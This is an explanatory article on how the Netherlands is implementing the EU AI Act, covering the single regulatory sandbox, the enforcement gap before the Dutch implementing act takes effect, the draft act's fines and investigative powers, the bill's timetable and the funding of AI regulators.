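The market surveillance authorities must also work together before a product reaches the market. They will set up a single regulatory sandbox for all sectors. When the letter was written, the deadline for this was August 2026.

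The cabinet's sandbox will give providers legal and technical advice rather than a place to run experiments, and it will not supply data or computing infrastructure. The State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate promised that the authorities would be flexible and open to innovation, but they cannot suspend any rules.

Under Article 4.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the authority that would supervise a system once it is on sale also handles it in the sandbox. A developer of recruitment software would therefore deal with the AP, and a developer of AI for lifts with the labour inspectorate. A ministerial regulation can designate one authority to receive applications on behalf of the others, so developers would not have to work out which authority is responsible for their system.

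If a system falls under several authorities, each can admit it after informing the others. The draft does not require them to choose a lead authority. AP and RDI had proposed that each project have one, and that all regulators, including those outside the ten, be invited to take part. Without such an arrangement, a company could follow one authority's advice and later discover that another reads the same rule differently.

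The AI Act allows providers in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under certain conditions. The AP would advise the responsible authority on whether a provider meets those conditions, which is one of the few safeguards in Article 4.1 itself. JA21 asked what would protect fundamental rights, safety and transparency, and who would supervise activities in the sandbox. The ordinary rules continue to apply there, so the risk is smaller than the name suggests.

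The VVD asked how one sandbox could serve both online businesses and companies that test products on land, on water and in the air. It also asked where a physical site would be, why the cabinet did not want several sandboxes, and whether the whole country could become one. The letter makes some of these questions less pressing, because advice does not need a test site and calling the whole country a sandbox would not exempt anyone from the Act.

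D66 asked how start-ups and research institutions with little legal expertise would be able to take part, which is harder to answer. Each authority may limit the capacity it makes available and must refuse applications above that limit. A ministerial regulation can set selection criteria and fees that vary by type of participant. The AFM could not yet estimate how many financial companies would apply or how much staff time they would need.

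## What can be enforced before the Dutch act takes effect, and who pays?

Until the implementing act takes effect, no Dutch authority can enforce the AI Act itself, although its duties bind companies and public bodies directly. The cabinet knowingly accepted this gap. In the April letter, the State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy pointed out that a delay in the implementing act does not suspend anyone's duties.

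In the Tweede Kamer's written questions, members of PRO asked what accepting a late Dutch act meant, and JA21 asked which powers regulators could use in the meantime. The answer depends on which parts of the AI Act already apply and whether another law covers the same conduct.

### Which duties apply in December 2026?

The enforcement gap is narrower than it looked in April because the AI omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products to August 2028. Under the original timetable, the Annex III requirements would have applied with no Dutch authority able to check compliance. The cabinet had expected the omnibus negotiations to push some dates back.

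| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Who can act before the Dutch act takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | Dutch regulators, but only under other laws |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | The Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | The AI Office if one provider makes both model and system; otherwise Dutch regulators, under other laws |
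| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2027 | Dutch regulators, under other laws |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | August 2028 | The product inspectorates, under existing product safety law |

Seven of the ten authorities, the five product inspectorates and the two court supervisors, would supervise only high-risk AI. The requirements for high-risk AI do not apply yet, so the delay in the Dutch act affects these authorities little. The enforcement gap mainly affects the AP and the AFM, which are due to supervise the bans and the transparency duties.

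The bans have now applied for 22 months without a Dutch supervisor. The transparency rules of August 2026 are only partly enforceable in the Netherlands, though Monterie described them as strict and legally enforceable. The AI Office can act against a company that builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model. But no authority can yet enforce the AI Act against a small software firm that runs a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it to web shops, where it poses as an employee.

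Some of these breaches will probably never lead to a fine. Dutch general administrative law allows a sanction only if a rule already set out both the breach and the sanction when the breach took place. Once the act is in force, the AP could stop a banned practice that is still going on, but a company that had already ended the practice would be unlikely to face a sanction.

### What can regulators do under other laws?

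The cabinet stressed that the AI Act adds to existing law, under which the ACM can already act on algorithms that mislead consumers, the RDI on those in telecom networks and the AP on those that process personal data. The AP has the broadest powers of the three. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it can intervene when processing is unlawful, unfair or not transparent, even if an organisation is still planning it.

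Existing law already covers much of what some of the bans prohibit. A photo of a recognisable face is personal data, so the AP does not need the AI Act to act against a company that scrapes such photos from the internet for a facial recognition database. In 2024 it fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database of this kind.

PRO's members cited press coverage of how Meta collects photos for AI and asked who could act against the company. The AI Act may help less than they assumed, because its ban covers scraping that builds or expands facial recognition databases, and training a general AI model on users' photos does not necessarily involve that.

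Other bans and duties have weaker substitutes. Manipulation, for example, does not always involve personal data. If an app used the same manipulative technique on every user without knowing anything about them, the AP could not act, and the ACM could act only if the app also broke consumer law.

Enforcement is also weak for public bodies. If a municipality's chatbot poses as a civil servant, the AP could examine what happens to the personal data residents type in, but it could not enforce the AI Act's rule that people must be able to know they are talking to a machine.

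Even where another law applies, the regulator can use only that law's remedies. The AP can stop an organisation from processing data unlawfully, but it cannot order a supplier to recall a faulty system from all its customers.

The CDA asked how the cabinet would give companies and citizens legal certainty in the meantime, and D66 asked how organisations would learn what their duties are. This uncertainty is a problem for companies that want to comply. The draft Dutch act would require the authorities to agree on a protocol for interpreting the AI Act's terms, but nothing obliges them to draw it up yet.

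### What would the draft act add?

Article 3.7 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* would let authorities impose fines up to the ceilings in Article 99 of the AI Act. Each ceiling is a fixed amount or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
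| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| High-risk requirements, transparency duties and rules for notified bodies | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

The draft also applies the middle ceiling to several duties that Article 99(4) does not list. These include the duty to report serious incidents, the fundamental-rights test that some organisations must carry out before using high-risk AI, and the duty to explain certain decisions to the people they affect.

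The draft names three authorities to supervise organisations' duty regarding the AI literacy of their staff, but they could only issue orders, not fines. The AI Act lets member states decide how far to fine public bodies. The draft's article on fines currently makes no exception for them, so a municipality could be fined like a company.

For most people, the corrective powers will probably matter more than the fines. An authority could order repairs and recalls. It could also act when a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, or when a system meets every requirement but still poses a risk. If the company does not comply, the authority could take the necessary steps itself and charge the company for them.

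Some systems reach users only through a website or an app, and their makers may be hard to find. If a system poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the authority could order whoever controls the site or app to remove content, restrict access or show users a warning. If that person does not comply in time, the authority could turn to an online service provider, such as a hosting company. An examining judge must approve such an order first, and it must not lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered.

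The draft also gives inspectors two powers of investigation that go beyond the ordinary rules:

- **Using a false identity.** Inspectors could obtain an AI system, or access to one, without revealing who they are. This is useful because a company may treat a regulator differently from a customer. Inspectors must record in writing why they needed the power, which false details they gave, and what they did and found. They do not need a judge's approval.
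- **Entering a home.** Dutch supervisors normally need the occupant's consent. The draft would let inspectors enter without it, for instance when someone runs an AI business from home, but only if an examining judge authorises it. The request must show that entry is proportionate and that a lighter measure would not be enough.

The article on homes seems to contain a mistake. It gives the minister the right to appeal a judge's refusal, even when the AP or the AFM made the request. The article on websites and apps gives that right to the authority itself.

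### How would this work for products?

These enforcement powers do not cover the high-risk requirements for AI in Annex I products. Article 1.2 of the draft excludes those requirements from the chapters on designation and enforcement. The inspectorates would instead use the sector laws they already apply, which the draft extends to AI.

Under the amended Warenwet, which covers consumer goods, lifts and machines, the responsible minister could impose fines up to the same Article 99 ceilings. The amended telecommunications law allows the same fines for radio equipment and extends its existing enforcement rules to the AI inside that equipment.

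This suits the inspectorates, because they can check a lift and its AI in one inspection and under one law. But a single product can end up under two sets of enforcement rules. For example, if a talking doll counted as high-risk AI, the NVWA would enforce the high-risk requirements under the Warenwet, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the doll also manipulated children in a way the AI Act bans, the AP would enforce that ban under the implementing act, with a maximum fine more than twice as high.

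Until the Dutch act takes effect, the inspectorates keep their powers over unsafe products. For example, the NVWA can act against a dangerous toy whether the fault is in its battery or its software.

### How far has the bill come?

The public consultation ran for six weeks, and the cabinet planned the compulsory tests for the same period. Each intended market surveillance authority had to assess whether it could carry out and enforce its new tasks. The Ministry of Justice and Security, the advisory board on regulatory burden and the Council for the Judiciary each had its own test. The AP had two roles, because it also advises on legislation that affects personal data.

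After that, the letter sets out four steps:

1. The ministry revises the bill and its explanatory memorandum, and the council of ministers discusses them.
2. The Council of State gives its advice.
3. The cabinet deals with that advice, makes sure the bill is fully funded and submits it to the Tweede Kamer.
4. Both houses of parliament debate and approve the bill, after which the government publishes it and brings it into force.

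Civil servants at the Ministerie van Economische Zaken expected to take the bill to the council of ministers around the summer of 2026. The bill's article on registering high-risk AI in critical infrastructure was still blank, and the cabinet had promised to include the changes from the AI omnibus where necessary.

Money was still an obstacle in the autumn. On 17 November, the MPs El Boujdaini, Kathmann and Zwinkels tabled a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), which stated that the government had not yet reserved any money for AI supervision from 2028. They asked the government to work out what supervision requires and to inform parliament in the run-up to the spring budget memorandum of 2027.

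The cabinet had made full funding a condition for submitting the bill, so the bill had probably not reached the Tweede Kamer by then. If the cabinet waits for the spring memorandum, the two houses will have little more than half a year to pass the bill before the Annex III requirements apply in December 2027. The gap would then extend beyond the bans and transparency duties to recruitment, education, policing and the other high-risk uses.

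The VVD asked whether the European Commission might start infringement proceedings, and whether other member states were also late. The Commission could start proceedings, because the deadline for designating authorities has passed. The Netherlands could be fined only if it lost the case and then failed to comply with the judgment. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a member state in its first judgment for failing to report how it transposed a directive, but the AI Act is a regulation.

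PRO's members worried less about this deadline than about what they called a pattern of late digital legislation. Their concern seems justified, since the delay is worst for people whom a banned or deceptive system harms in the meantime.

### Who pays?

The letter promises no money. The cabinet wrote that the regulators must be able to carry out their new tasks properly, and that this could require extra funds or reordering priorities within existing budgets. The authorities were to work out the costs themselves.

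The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the RDI and the AP's algorithm directorate €3.1 million between them in 2024 to prepare the new system, according to answers to parliamentary questions that the Tweede Kamer (2024) published. The two were still writing their advice at the time. Because the money was for preparation, the amount is little help in estimating what ten authorities will need each year to investigate companies and test their systems.

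The regulators had warned against leaving funding until last. In the third letter of advice, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), they wanted each authority to receive funds and start preparing while the ministries wrote the legislation, since the AI Act was already in force and had hard deadlines. The cabinet's order of events makes this difficult, because an authority can hardly hire AI specialists for a task that it does not formally have and that nobody has yet funded.

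PRO's members asked whether "fully funded" meant that the regulators would get all the extra money they need. It does not have to, because a bill is funded once the budget covers its costs, and the cabinet can cover them by moving money away from other work. The condition protects the treasury against an unfunded law, but the AP's existing tasks could still lose funding.

PRO's members noted that the AP had said several times that it needed more money for its current work, and they called it unrealistic to expect AI supervision without considerably higher costs. They feared that the AP would have to choose between its duties. D66 wanted the cabinet to agree that existing supervision must not suffer. The CDA asked how the cabinet would avoid giving regulators tasks they lacked the money or specialists to carry out.

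The AI Act supports these parties. Article 70(3), which the November motion cites, obliges member states to give their authorities adequate resources. Reordering priorities could satisfy that article only if an authority has work it can safely drop, and the cabinet has not identified any.

Companies would bear part of the cost. Article 3.9 of the draft lets an authority charge a company for the costs of using its powers over that company's AI system, at rates the minister sets. The minister could also let authorities charge for places in the sandbox and for their work on real-world tests of AI systems. Because these charges depend on how many cases an authority handles, they do not pay for the staff it must recruit and train before it can open its first investigation.

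Money may not solve the staff shortage either. JA21 pointed out that AI specialists are scarce and asked how every regulator would find enough of them. D66 asked whether the intended authorities currently had enough technical expertise. If the authorities shared specialists through the AP and the RDI, they would need fewer, but the AP and the RDI would have to hire first.

The timing makes this harder. The Annex III requirements, which will bring the AP most of its new work, start to apply in December 2027. El Boujdaini and Kathmann found no money reserved for the period that begins a month later.
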